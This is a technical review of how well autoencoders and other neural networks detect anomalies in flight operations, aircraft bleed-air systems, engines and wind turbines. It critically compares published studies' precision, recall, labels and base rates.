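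When Memarzadeh and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the unsorted mixture of take-offs, its precision was on average about 24% higher than that of the two older methods, and its recall 26% higher. Training it only on ordinary take-offs increased these leads to 58% and 46%. ADOPT still outperformed the autoencoder by about 11% in precision and 7% in recall. The researchers wrote that their method needed testing on more complex data before being adopted in a safety programme.

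Comparisons of this kind don't show how many alarms were false. *Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational Data Using Deep Learning* (Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler, 2023), a set of presentation slides, lists low precision, many false positives and low reliability as drawbacks of the method. It also reports that training on ordinary take-offs instead of the mixture raised precision by 36.8 percentage points. Since precision can't exceed 100%, the version trained on the mixture had a precision of at most 63.2%, so more than a third of its alarms were false.

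Anomalies could well be harder to detect in real operations. If the mixture was the same as in the 2020 paper, one take-off in 31 was anomalous. If such take-offs were ten times rarer and the detector otherwise performed the same, its precision would be at most about 15%.

### Networks against an airline's rules

Airlines already have exceedance rules, so they need to know what a network would add. Jasra and colleagues at the University of Malta tested this using an archive that NASA made public in 2012, which holds about 170,000 US flights by 35 aircraft from 2001–2003 and 2010. They took 2,500 flights by three aircraft into Detroit, Minneapolis and Memphis, and analysed 132 parameters over the last three minutes of each. The rules they used for comparison were six standard conditions for a stable approach, covering glide path, airspeed, descent rate, engine power, flaps and landing gear.

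Jasra and colleagues built all their networks as autoencoders. Besides LSTM, GRU and convolutional versions, they tried two that use attention, a mechanism that relates any moment in a series directly to any other instead of passing a memory forward step by step:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d) V

For every time step, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. The product QK<sup>T</sup> scores how relevant each time step is to each of the others, and a scaling factor based on d, the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A Transformer uses attention instead of recurrence, while the other network adds an attention layer to an LSTM.

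Each network's threshold was its largest error on any flight classed as normal. Experts had judged 25 of the 115 test flights to be anomalous.

| Method | Anomalies found, of 25 | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-approach rules | 22 | 1.00 |
| LSTM or GRU | 20 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional network | 22 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 23 | 1.00 |
| LSTM with attention | 24 | 1.00 |

Jasra and colleagues' results fall short of the compelling case they see for moving from rules to networks. The best network beat the rules by two flights, the convolutional network only equalled them, and the plain recurrent networks did worse. The three anomalies that the rules missed lay outside the six conditions. The LSTM with attention missed only one flight, so it must have found at least two of those three. This favours running a network alongside the rules.

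The number of false alarms is less clear. A precision of 0.83 with 20 correct detections implies four false alarms, but according to the text, all the LSTM and GRU detections were correct. The text also lists 34 normal flights as false positives for the rules, which would make the rules' precision 39%, not 1.00, unless the rules had correctly passed those flights. The study therefore doesn't show which method would waste less of an analyst's time.

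Jasra and colleagues trained and checked the networks on 2,189 flights that an outlier-detection algorithm, rather than an expert, had classed as normal. This saves a lot of work, but the algorithm would class a bad habit as normal if many crews shared it.

Schwaiger, Fernández and colleagues also used an algorithm to label their test data in *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Unknown Hazards detection during Approach Phase* (2019). A clustering method gave an outlier score to each of 35,000 real approaches to one runway at Barcelona. They trained an LSTM autoencoder on the 12,011 flights with a score of zero and counted the other 22,989 as anomalies of varying severity. The network flagged 74% of these anomalies, including almost all the severe ones, but was less reliable at detecting the mild ones.

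By that definition, two thirds of the approaches were anomalous. Flagging 74% of the anomalous ones means about 17,000 alarms, or nearly half of the flights in the study, which is more than any safety department could review. The result shows only that two algorithms tend to classify the same flights as unusual, not that those flights were unsafe.

### Late flaps, high paths and fast approaches

NASA has also published a labelled extract of its flight archive. *Curated 4 Class Anomaly Detection Data Set* (Matthews, 2022) contains 160-second recordings of about 99,000 final approaches, taken as the aircraft passed 1,000 feet. NASA's documentation, *DASHlink multi-class anomaly classification data*, lists four classes of approach: normal, high speed, high path and late flaps.

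Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder Using Random Fourier Transformation*, used 16,000 of these approaches and ten variables. They wanted to correct a known weakness of neural networks, which learn slow, smooth patterns first and may never learn the rapid ones. Their remedy is to transform the readings x before the network receives them:

γ(x) = [cos(2πb<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>x), sin(2πb<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>x), …, cos(2πb<sub>m</sub><sup>T</sup>x), sin(2πb<sub>m</sub><sup>T</sup>x)]

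Each b is a list of random numbers, one for every variable. When those numbers are large, a small change in the readings changes the sine and cosine a lot, which makes fine detail easier for the network to learn. The transformation turned the ten variables into 64 features. The table shows the results for the convolutional variational autoencoder, averaged over ten training runs.

| Anomaly | Precision, original | Recall, original | Precision, Fourier features | Recall, Fourier features |
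|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late flaps | 62% | 59% | 63% | 78% |
| High path | 41% | 12% | 59% | 31% |
| High speed | 51% | 5% | 53% | 7% |

The features clearly help with late flaps and high paths. They helped an ordinary convolutional autoencoder even more on late flaps, raising recall from 54% to 85% and precision from 50% to 59%. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues also tried training the numbers in b instead of leaving them random, but found no consistent benefit.

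Each of the six versions tested found less than 9% of the fast approaches, even though excessive speed is among the easiest events to catch with a rule. The choice of variables may partly explain this. Crews fly an approach at a target speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, but the 20 variables listed in NASA's documentation include only the airspeed, not the target speed or the weight. The network therefore can't tell from airspeed alone whether a speed is normal for a heavy aircraft or dangerously high for a light one.

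These results come from the same archive as the Malta study, in which the best network found 24 of 25 anomalies. The difference in results is probably due more to the tests than to the networks. Jasra and colleagues used 132 parameters from three aircraft at three airports, and their test set was small enough for people to examine each flight. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues used a much larger and more varied sample with far fewer variables, which is closer to searching all of an airline's flights for unspecified anomalies. The archive ends in 2010, so neither study covers recent flights.

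### Who decides whether a flagged flight matters

Nanduri and Sherry planted the anomalies in their flights themselves, so they didn't need anyone to judge them. With real data, people have to decide whether a flight is anomalous. Memarzadeh and colleagues state in the abstract to their 2023 presentation that specialists must review whatever the unsupervised network flags. In an earlier NASA project on airline data, *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events Using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms* (2014), a team of independent experts validated every anomaly. Jasra and colleagues describe a blind analysis by human experts, but don't say how many experts took part or how often they disagreed. They credit the validation to one of the paper's authors, an employee of the company QuAero.

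Schwaiger and colleagues, who had help from Iberia's safety department, reviewed one outlier with a ground speed of about 150 knots near the runway and a normal airspeed of about 140. The aircraft was descending at 1,150 feet per minute, above the usual limit of 1,000. They attributed this to a tailwind of about 11 knots and classed the approach as hazardous and unstable. An exceedance rule would also have caught the descent rate.

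Another crew had switched off the autopilot unusually early, 12 nautical miles out, and had not fully extended the flaps. The aircraft's descent rate jumped twice but stayed within the limit. Schwaiger and colleagues found no particular hazard in this flight but suggested that such cases could reveal risky habits that no rule covers. Other outliers came from badly calibrated sensors or errors in decoding the data.

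Data problems are also common in radar tracks. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) presents tracks that were flagged because of noisy altitude readings, noisy speeds and missing data. In one case at Van Nuys Airport in California, experts concluded that the "flight" may have been a transponder test on the ground. Such alarms are useful to whoever maintains the database, but a safety analyst still has to spend time ruling them out.

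Reusing past reviews can reduce this work. Memarzadeh and colleagues' second network learns from a few flights that experts have labelled and many that they haven't, and spreads each label to similar flights. The experts' opinion of what matters shapes the detector, which may make it worse at finding things they have never considered.

### Live use in the cockpit

Nanduri and Sherry conclude that recurrent networks are suitable for detecting anomalies in real time on the flight deck. In *Anomaly Detection in Aircraft Performance Data*, the master's thesis on which the paper is based, Nanduri also proposes that the networks alert the crew.

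The argument rests on a recurrent network's ability to score readings as they arrive, which makes live use possible in principle. The kernel and clustering methods first process the whole sequence. But a convolutional network can also score a sliding window of recent readings, so recurrent networks aren't the only ones with this advantage over the older methods.

Nanduri and Sherry tested their software by having it score 22 simulated approaches that were already complete. They did not run it on aircraft equipment, measure how long before landing an alarm would come, or show an alert to a pilot. They also did not test it over the many hours of ordinary flying in which a cockpit system could raise false alarms. The paper supports using such a network for review after the flight, but live alerts remain a proposal.

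Later studies on real flights haven't filled the gap. Jasra and colleagues aligned their flights by counting back from touchdown, whose exact time isn't known until the aircraft lands. Schwaiger and colleagues gave their network a complete landing attempt as a single input. They suggested a real-time version that could warn crews and controllers, but did not build it.

A NASA demonstration on streaming radar data, described in slides by Memarzadeh and colleagues, comes closest to live operation. When the software receives a message that an aircraft has landed at one of 30 major US airports, it retrieves the last 20 nautical miles of the aircraft's track and writes a report if the autoencoder's error exceeds the threshold. The examples in the slides include a short turn onto the final approach at Philadelphia and a possible misalignment with the runway at Denver, both labeled only as candidates.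 Although the data arrive live, the alarm comes after the landing and goes to people on the ground.

Work on air-traffic control is at a similar stage. *GURU* (2026) describes a platform that sorts traffic anomalies into data-quality, operational, safety-relevant and routing problems, and gives a confidence value and supporting evidence for each. The platform has been assessed on replays of recorded traffic, and the paper lists a trial under realistic operating conditions as future work.

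## Do they warn of faults in aircraft systems and engines?

A sticking valve or a worn bearing may affect dozens of flights before it fails, whereas a badly flown approach is over within minutes. A detector thus has time to warn of the fault, if the fault changes the data enough. Testing such detectors requires flight records matched with maintenance records, which airlines rarely publish. The largest public collection is *Pneuma*, which Lin and colleagues, two of whom work for China Southern Airlines, compiled from ordinary airline flights between December 2021 and June 2026. Detectors trained only on its healthy flights did little better than chance. Two company studies of narrower problems had better results, but one detector missed most of the faults and the other raised about 66 false alarms for every correct one.

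### Nine faults in the bleed air system

The data set has nine parts, each covering one fault on one type of aircraft. The faults include defective valves, leaking ducts and faulty sensing lines (the thin pipes through which sensors measure pressure). The Boeing 787's cabin air comes from electric compressors instead of the engines, and its fault is in a compressor. Lin and colleagues took the date of each fault and the aircraft affected from maintenance logs.

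Besides the warning period of 100 flights before each fault, the data set includes normal flights, none of which fall within the 500 flights before a fault or the 50 flights after one. The researchers left out the remaining flights because a part may already be deteriorating 300 flights before its fault, and readings can be unsettled just after a repair. Leaving them out separates the two groups cleanly, but a detector in service would have to score those flights too.

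Each warning period contains at most 100 flights, so the 13,310 warning flights must come from more than 130 faults. The labels depend only on dates, so some of these flights may show no symptoms, which makes it reasonable to require a detector to catch only 10% of them.

The measure, P@R10, is the precision at the point where the detector reaches that target. Software ranks the test flights by anomaly score and works down the list until it has found 10% of the warning flights:

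P@R10 = precision(k*), where k* = min{k : recall(k) ≥ 0.10}

k is the number of flights taken from the top of the list. If a test set contained 200 warning flights, and the 20th of them was the 80th flight on the list, P@R10 would be 25%. Lin and colleagues use the measure to compare rankings, not as a threshold for deployment. An airline would have to set its threshold before knowing which flights preceded a fault.

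### Scores against the base rate

Lin and colleagues tested five dedicated anomaly detectors, all trained only on normal flights. The best, Anomaly Transformer, averaged 23.1% over the nine faults, and the other four averaged 19.7% to 21.4%. They also tested nine classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both normal and warning flights. The best of these, VSFormer, averaged 60.2%.

A detector that ranked the flights at random would have a precision close to the base rate. The table compares the scores with base rates calculated from the number of normal and warning flights in each part of the data.

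| Aircraft and fault | Base rate | Five detectors, lowest to highest | VSFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320, sensing line | 14.8% | 5.9–18.4% | 100% |
| A320, high-pressure valve | 28.7% | 9.3–43.1% | 64.9% |
| A320, pressure-regulating valve | 23.1% | 15.1–30.5% | 36.4% |
| A320, duct leak | 16.6% | 13.2–29.2% | 65.5% |
| A320, regulating-valve leak | 15.1% | 9.5–34.1% | 36.6% |
| A321, sensing line | 12.3% | 4.4–10.1% | 56.4% |
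| A321, duct leak | 16.8% | 20.4–34.1% | 59.3% |
| B787, cabin air compressor | 24.8% | 23.0–37.6% | 28.8% |
| B777, regulating and shutoff valve | 12.5% | 6.6–47.1% | 94.1% |
| Average | 18.3% | 19.7–23.1% | 60.2% |

The share of warning flights in the test sets may differ from these whole-set rates. Each score is also based on a few dozen correctly flagged flights at most, so small differences mean little. Even so, 19 of the 45 detector scores are below the base rate. All five detectors scored below it on the A321 sensing line and above it on the A321 duct leak. No detector was consistently good. TranAD, for example, scored best of the five on the 777 valve (47.1%) and worst on the A321 sensing line (4.4%).

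In a rough calculation from the averages, with a base rate of 18.3% and a precision of 23.1%, a detector that flags 10% of the warning flights also flags about 7.5% of the normal ones. At an airline where only one flight in 100 was in a warning period, its precision would fall to about 1.3%. VSFormer flags about 1.5% of the normal flights, so its precision there would be about 6%.

### Why healthy and faulty flights scored alike

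Lin and colleagues think the networks reconstructed data from healthy and faulty flights about equally well because early signs of a fault are too weak to stand out from the ordinary variation between flights.

The scoring method may also have hidden some faults. Each A320 flight in the test has 2,235 time steps of 17 variables, and its score is the average error over all of these roughly 38,000 values. A valve that responds late and distorts two variables for 20 time steps would affect only 40 values, or about 0.1% of the total. An unusual but harmless climb could easily change the average more.

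More complex networks did not solve the problem. In a separate comparison of six general-purpose models, also trained only on normal flights, the best was DLinear, a simple linear model. It averaged 28.6%, more than any of the five dedicated detectors. DLinear was also the best of the six at forecasting how a normal flight would continue. Across the six models, lower forecasting error went with higher precision (correlation −0.95). Six models are too few to establish this pattern, but it makes sense because a fault stands out more when the errors on healthy flights are smaller.

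### Classifiers trained on known faults

On the A320 sensing line, three classifiers had a precision of 100%, while no detector exceeded 18.4%. A classifier can learn that a particular mismatch between two pressures matters, even if it hardly changes the average error. Lin and colleagues conclude that reliable detection may require learning from some examples of faults as well as from normal behaviour.

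VSFormer's 60.2% does not show how well it would recognise a new fault. Lin and colleagues split the flights associated with each fault by time, using 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, so flights leading up to the same fault on the same aircraft appear in both the training and the test set. A classifier could score well by recognising the aircraft, for instance from a sensor that always reads slightly high, without learning what the fault looks like. Testing it on new faults would require keeping every flight before certain faults out of training, and preferably every flight by certain aircraft.

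Splitting the data by time should also put the test flights closest to the fault, when its symptoms are strongest. A correct flag on one of them may give only a few flights' warning, far less than the 100-flight warning period. The detectors also had the advantage of these stronger symptoms and still did badly.

Labels also do not explain the whole gap between the two groups. DLinear averaged 36.8% as a classifier, only eight points more than when it learned from normal flights alone. On the 787 compressor, VSFormer scored 28.8%, barely above the base rate and lower than three of the five detectors.

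### Compressor bearings at an airline

An earlier study of the same 787 component, *Anomaly Detection in Airliner Centrifugal Compressor Using Sensor Data* (Shigetomi, Imamura and colleagues, 2023), used a much smaller network and had a narrower aim. The researchers, all but one of whom worked for All Nippon Airways, analysed 44,118 flights by 40 Boeing 787-9s to try to detect wear in the compressor's bearings. These bearings run on a thin film of unfiltered air and gradually collect dust. A worn bearing should make the shaft harder to turn, so the motor should draw more power.

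Their network has a single hidden layer of ten nodes. It predicts the motor's power during the climb from the rotation speed, the inlet pressure and the position of one valve. The researchers trained a new version on the first 100 flights after each compressor replacement, so that they could compare a compressor with its own early performance. The error for a flight counts only power above the prediction:

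e = (1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> max(p<sub>t</sub> − p̂<sub>t</sub>, 0)

The method raises an alarm when the average of e over all flights in the past 21 days exceeds 0.35. Two compressors work in parallel, and a weak one can make the other work harder, so if both exceed the limit, the method flags only the one with the larger increase.

The method gave advance warning of 18 of 47 cases of bearing wear, a recall of 38%. Nine other alarms were not followed by a confirmed failure within six months, so the precision was 67%. Recall was 30% for bearings with only minor wear and 53% for those that had jammed.

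These results come from past records, and Shigetomi and colleagues based the alarm rule on their earlier analysis of them. They also excluded five aircraft with domestic seating because the errors for those aircraft varied with the seasons. In 75 earlier repair reports, worn bearings accounted for 55% of the failures and motor insulation for 40%. If that mix still holds, a detector that catches 38% of the bearing cases would anticipate only about a fifth of all compressor failures.

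Missing a fault in this component mainly costs money, because the aircraft's control unit shuts down a failed compressor and continues with the other. The airline may also postpone the repair for a limited time. Shigetomi and colleagues still judge that the method needs to improve, given the cost of inspections.

The 67% is not directly comparable with the detectors' 23.0–37.6% on the compressor data in *Pneuma*, because it counts alarms based on three weeks of flying, while the detectors' figures count single flights. Still, the airline's method may have done better because it used a measurement closely tied to the way the bearing wears, compared each compressor with its own past and averaged out the variation between flights.

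### Engines in airline service

Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield also compare each machine with its own past behaviour. *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults* (2026), by Ameri, Montana and colleagues, describes a two-stage detector. The first network predicts an engine's temperatures, pressures and fuel flow from its shaft speed, altitude, airspeed and the outside temperature. An autoencoder then compresses the differences between the measured and predicted values into a short code, z.

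During training, a penalty keeps the codes for the same engine close together. The penalty has a weight of e<sup>−γΔt</sup>, where Δt is the time between two flights and γ reflects the expected rate of wear, so it is strongest for flights close in time. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the latest code and c, the average code for the engine's previous few records:

s = ‖z − c‖²

Ordinary wear moves z and c together and leaves the score low, whereas a sudden change in the engine raises the score. The method could therefore miss a fault that develops as slowly as ordinary wear.

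Ameri and colleagues tested the detector on more than three years of cruise data from 138 engines in service. It caught 81.8% of the records labelled as faulty, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Only 1.5% of the records it flagged were labelled as faulty, because fewer than one record in 1,000 had that label. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unrecorded faults, since the researchers assumed that every record without a fault label was normal.

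They consider the detector useful despite its low precision. The faults affect fuel consumption and maintenance costs, not airworthiness. At the average base rate in *Pneuma*, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 90%, so the engine detector separated faulty from healthy records far better than the bleed-air detectors did, although the faults, labels and data differed. The study gives no lead times, so an airline can't tell how much notice it would have had.

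Ameri and colleagues also wanted to track the detector's recall and false alarms over the three years, but they lacked the labels to do so. They instead tracked the first network's prediction error, which rose steadily until they retrained the network. They acknowledge that a low prediction error does not guarantee that a detector will catch a new kind of fault.

Other researchers have had the same difficulty with labels. *Aircraft Fleet Health Monitoring with Anomaly Detection Techniques* describes autoencoders trained on cooling-unit data from a European airline's wide-body aircraft. High anomaly scores correlated with failures in the maintenance logs, and some scores rose several flights before the failure. That is encouraging, but a correlation does not show how many alarms were false or how many faults were missed.

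Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Health Monitoring Framework for Aircraft Engine System using Deep Neural Network* (2019), had no fault labels for their 2,044 airline flights. Their network flagged a 22-second drop in power lever angle, fan speed and core speed during cruise. They suggested a temporary autopilot malfunction or a pilot error, but could not check either explanation. An engine monitor may therefore raise an alarm about how a crew handled a healthy engine.

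### Simulated engines and a laboratory jet

Airlines repair engines before they fail, so complete records of deterioration are rare. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* explains that researchers therefore often use C-MAPSS, a set of simulated turbofan data from NASA that has become the standard benchmark. The simulated engines start in different states of health and deteriorate until they fail.

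Some researchers label the first 60% of each engine's life as normal and the last 40% as abnormal. With these labels, every engine develops a fault and 40% of its operating life counts as abnormal, a far higher share than in an airline's fleet.

Even on simulated data, a detector can miss steady deterioration. Hartwell, Montana and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed digital twins for health monitoring*, used a part of C-MAPSS with 21 sensors and six operating conditions. They trained a convolutional network for each sensor on the first half of each engine's life. Each network predicts both a value, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. With y as the measured value, the anomaly score is

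d = (y − μ)² / σ²

The average score rose from 0.98 in the first half of the test data to 3.47 in the second, but in one of the six operating conditions it stayed low as the engines deteriorated. The networks' predictions were poor in that condition, but their estimated uncertainty, σ, was large, and dividing the squared error by σ² kept the score low. An error of 5 degrees gives a score of 25 when σ is 1 degree, but only 1 when σ is 5 degrees. Hartwell and colleagues accept some missed deterioration in exchange for fewer false alerts where the networks' estimated uncertainty is high.

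In *RAVEN* (2025), Almesafri, Ragab and colleagues tested their method on a real engine, a small laboratory jet with a maximum thrust of 200 kilograms-force. One LSTM predicts the engine's vibration, temperatures and pressures from operating conditions such as fuel flow, and an LSTM autoencoder looks for unusual patterns in the prediction errors. The system flagged abnormal pressure and vibration in two runs, one with air bubbles in the oil pump and one with a suspected crack in the diffuser, the part that slows the air leaving the compressor. Both results agree with the engineers' notes, but the notes are too imprecise to calculate error rates.

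The study's error rates come from three runs of about an hour each, in which the engine vibrated too much at low speed. Every alarm was correct when scored by event, and recall averaged 83.3%, with the detector catching all the events in two runs and half of them in the third. Precision averaged 31.1% and recall 57.4% when scored by individual reading. In one run, none of the flagged readings coincided with a labelled one, but the event scores were still 100% because an alarm also counted as correct if it came shortly before or after an event.

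Almesafri and colleagues assigned the labels by a fixed rule, marking every reading with vibration above 4 mm/s at speeds below 22,000 revolutions per minute. A conventional limit on vibration would therefore have found every event without a neural network. The researchers also chose the 99th-percentile threshold because it gave the best results on the same three runs. Their results show that the method responds to strong vibration, but not that it can find faults a simple limit would miss.

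Almesafri and colleagues argue that false alarms are acceptable in engine monitoring because an unnecessary inspection is far better than an engine failure. Ameri and colleagues stress that false alarms burden staff and quickly erode their trust. These positions are compatible up to a point, since extra alarms make an aircraft safer only while engineers still act on them.

### Results from live service

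No airline, manufacturer or aviation authority appears to have published the recall and false-alarm rate of a neural-network detector in live service together with the number of faults those figures are based on. A few companies use such detectors, or closely related systems, and have published some information about them.

Hartwell and colleagues' network runs on Rolls-Royce Pearl 15 engines and selects which data to send to the ground. An engine's sensors produce more than a gigabyte of data an hour, and the system has to cut this by a factor of about 1,000. A poor choice loses useful data, but it doesn't ground an aircraft or shut down an engine.

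Hartwell and colleagues' evidence from real flights is a replay of 116 recorded flights with one confirmed fault, on flight 113. The networks, trained on the first 60 flights, gave high anomaly scores during the fault and during similar episodes three and six flights earlier, which the existing monitoring system had not detected. Hartwell and colleagues call these earlier episodes possible precursors. The pattern of errors suggested that a faulty sensor was the most likely cause. With only one confirmed fault, the replay can't establish an error rate.

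All Nippon Airways uses predictions in its everyday maintenance. Its presentation *The Endeavor and Vision* (2025) lists machine learning and multivariable anomaly detection among its techniques for moving from monitoring to prediction. In *All Nippon Airways Uses MATLAB to Predict Aircraft Component Failures*, a customer story from the software vendor MathWorks, the airline reports that it monitors flight data daily and has predicted several compressor bearing failures about a month ahead. We can't tell from these successes how many failures the airline missed or how many healthy compressors it flagged. *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data*, which draws on Boeing's experience with alerts deployed for many airlines, gives practical advice, such as how to combine alerts into ones that maintenance staff can act on.

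## How well do they catch developing faults in wind turbines?

In tests on historical records, autoencoders have detected signs of some generator faults months before the failure, and of at least one only a couple of days before. They are better at recognising a healthy turbine than at detecting a faulty one. The evidence comes mainly from a public benchmark of 95 cases, a study of one offshore wind farm and a few tests of newer network designs.

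### Early temperature models

From about 2009, engineers trained small neural networks to predict gearbox and generator temperatures, and looked for prediction errors that grew before a failure. Zaher and colleagues published one such method in 2009, and Bangalore and Tjernberg applied another to gearbox bearings in 2015. Liu and colleagues cite both when they criticise the field's reliance on private data, selected cases and random train-test splits.

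A few selected failures can show that a method sometimes works, but not how often. If a wind farm had 20 failures and a paper shows rising temperatures before three of them, the method could have caught anywhere from 15% to 100% of the failures. The three examples also don't show how often the method would raise false alarms on healthy turbines.

The Portuguese energy company EDP made detectors easier to compare by publishing turbine data with the dates when some faults began. It also held a competition, Hack the Wind, that judged detectors by the maintenance costs they could save. But the data contained little detail about each fault.

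### The CARE to Compare benchmark

Gück and colleagues built on EDP's data for their 2024 benchmark, *CARE to Compare*, and added two offshore farms.

| | Farm A | Farm B | Farm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Portugal, onshore | Germany, offshore | Germany, offshore | |
| Turbines | 5 | 9 | 22 | 36 |
| Cases with a fault | 11 | 6 | 27 | 44 |
| Normal cases | 11 | 9 | 31 | 51 |

Each case has a year of training data and a test period of 4 to 98 days. In a fault case, the test period includes an event, which runs from the first abnormal behaviour to the fault. The researchers added varying amounts of data before and after each event so that the length of the file wouldn't reveal whether it contained a fault. The 95 cases contain 89 years of turbine data. Many turbines supply several cases, so the cases are not fully independent.

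The researchers identified the faults from operators' feedback, service reports and fault logs, and confirmed the normal cases with operators' feedback and by inspecting the data. The start of each event was harder to establish. Farm A's log gave only the date of the fault, so they searched the preceding data for when the turbine began to behave abnormally. For the other two farms, they also had service reports and the operator's opinion. They think it very unlikely that any of these events began later than the labelled start, but some may have begun earlier.

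The benchmark counts any flag before the labelled start of a fault as false, so a detector that noticed a fault before the experts did would lose points. The benchmark also includes only events with a start date, which may have excluded faults that left no visible trace in the data. If so, a detector's recall on the benchmark would be higher than its recall on all of a farm's faults.

### The CARE score

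The CARE score combines four measures, each between 0 and 1. Three of them ignore readings taken while the turbine's status was abnormal.

| Part | Cases used | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fault | F-score over single readings, averaged over the cases |
| Accuracy | Normal | Share of readings correctly left unflagged |
| Reliability | All | F-score over whole cases, based on whether the detector raised an alarm |
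| Earliness | Fault | Weighted share of the event's readings that the detector flagged |

Both F-scores use β = ½. For reliability, an alarm means the criticality counter reached 72. An alarm at any time in a fault case's test period counts as correct, even if it comes before or after the event.

Earliness gives more weight to flags that come early in the event:

Earliness = Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub> / Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub>

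Here p<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the detector flags reading t and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w<sub>t</sub> is 1 for the first half of the event and then falls linearly to 0 at the fault.

The final score counts accuracy twice, to give the normal cases more influence:

CARE = (Coverage + Earliness + Reliability + 2 × Accuracy) / 5

There are two exceptions. A detector that catches no faults scores 0. Without this rule, a detector that never raised a flag would score 0.4 for its perfect accuracy alone. A detector with accuracy below 0.5 gets that accuracy as its score.

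Earliness is measured relative to the length of the event, not in days of notice. If an event lasts 20 days and a detector flags every reading in the last five days, the operator gets almost five days' notice, but the detector's earliness is only 0.08. A detector that flags all of a two-day event scores 1, although its operator has less than two days to react.

The score also depends heavily on the labelled start dates. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025), which adapts the score to heating equipment, identifies this as a limitation. Most of its data lack start dates, so it omits coverage and measures earliness against a fixed period in which staff could still act. Gück and colleagues also suggest weighting each fault by its repair cost, which they couldn't do because they had no costs for farms B and C.

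### The first benchmark results

Gück and colleagues compared their autoencoder with an isolation forest, a common method that splits the data at random and treats a reading as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. They also tested three trivial strategies.

| Method | CARE score |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.66 |
| Coin-flipping for each reading | 0.5 |
| Isolation forest | No better than coin-flipping |
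| Flag every reading | 0 |
| Flag nothing | 0 |

The isolation forest detected many anomalies but also flagged much of the normal data. The autoencoder recognised normal operation very well and did well on reliability, but it detected few anomalies overall.

If the autoencoder's accuracy was between 0.9 and 1, its score of 0.66 means that its other three measures averaged only 0.43 to 0.50. Gück and colleagues don't report how many of the 44 faults it caught, how many of the 51 normal cases raised an alarm, or which types of fault it missed. An operator can tell from these results that the autoencoder is better than the alternatives in the table, but not how many faults it would catch on a wind farm.

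The April 2024 preprint and the November 2024 journal version have the same number of cases, but the labels have since changed. The dataset's public record, Fraunhofer IEE's *Wind Turbine SCADA Data For Early Fault Detection* (2024), directs users to a later version with corrected labels. Liu and colleagues count 45 fault cases and 50 normal ones in version 6, which Fraunhofer IEE published in July 2025, so at least one label used to calculate the 0.66 is now different. They also tested a simpler statistical method on version 6, using turbines they had set aside. It caught 5 of 18 faults and raised four false alarms.

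### Thirteen failures at an offshore wind farm

A research group in Brussels studied fewer types of fault in more detail. *Scalable SCADA-driven failure prediction for offshore wind turbines* (Vervlimmeren, Chesterman and colleagues, 2025) uses about four years of data from a farm of more than 20 turbines, each rated above 8 megawatts, in the Dutch–Belgian part of the North Sea. The farm's maintenance records document eight gearbox failures, all caused by bearings, and five generator failures, all short circuits with a mechanical cause.

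Their autoencoder rebuilds hourly averages of component temperatures, along with readings such as wind speed, power and rotor speed. They trained it on the first 3,000 healthy observations from each turbine, or about four months of data. On healthy data not used for tuning, its average error was about 0.4 °C for both generator and gearbox temperatures.

To see whether the error grew before a failure, they divided the average error in unhealthy periods by the average error in healthy ones:

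UHH = mean absolute error, unhealthy / mean absolute error, healthy

A ratio of 1 would mean that the temperatures gave no warning. The ratio averaged 1.40 for the generator temperatures, with a maximum of 1.69, and 1.08 for the gearbox temperatures, with a maximum of 1.21. The average gearbox increase of 8% adds only about 0.03 °C to an error of 0.4 °C. Vervlimmeren and colleagues consider the maximum more relevant, because perhaps only one of the five gearbox temperatures responds to the damage. On both measures, the gearbox failures were clearly harder to detect than the generator failures.

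Plots show the error before three of the generator failures. In two cases, the generator ran hotter than predicted for several months. In the third, a clear peak appeared only a couple of days before the failure.

### Comparing each turbine with the rest of the farm

The autoencoder used 16 temperatures and other signals per turbine and produced more than 320 series of anomaly scores, most of them unrelated to any failure. Vervlimmeren and colleagues therefore designed a filter that assumes most turbines are healthy at any given time. The filter is meant to distinguish a fault such as a worn bearing, which usually affects one turbine, from a heatwave, which affects the whole farm.

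The autoencoder's errors are first converted into levels from −3 to 3. For each signal, the filter then averages how often each level occurred over windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 days, which gives a list of numbers, a, for every turbine. It finds the median of each number across the farm, m, and adds up the turbine's differences from those medians:

δ = Σ<sub>k</sub> |a<sub>k</sub> − m<sub>k</sub>|

The filter keeps a turbine's anomaly scores only while δ is above the 95th percentile for the farm at that time. Vervlimmeren and colleagues tried other distances and thresholds, but this combination worked best overall.

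The preprint of the study gives the totals for turbines that later failed, adding up the anomaly levels without their signs.

| Period | Before filtering | After filtering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days before a failure | 106,452 | 86,692 | −19% |
| Earlier healthy period of similar length | 16,980 | 5,557 | −67% |

The filter raised the ratio of the total before a failure to the healthy total from about 6 to about 16, so it removed much more noise than useful warning. Vervlimmeren and colleagues found 30 instances in which a single signal gave some warning of a failure. At least 22 were as clear after filtering as before, and the other eight were already marginal before filtering. After filtering, every gearbox failure still had at least one warning signal, and every generator failure had at least two.

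That is not a recall of 100%, because the researchers knew when each failure had happened and counted signals that gave only slight warning. They also did not set a rule for when an operator would have received an alarm, and they did not count false alarms. The healthy total of 5,557 can't be converted into a number of alarms, because it could represent a few long episodes or many short ones.

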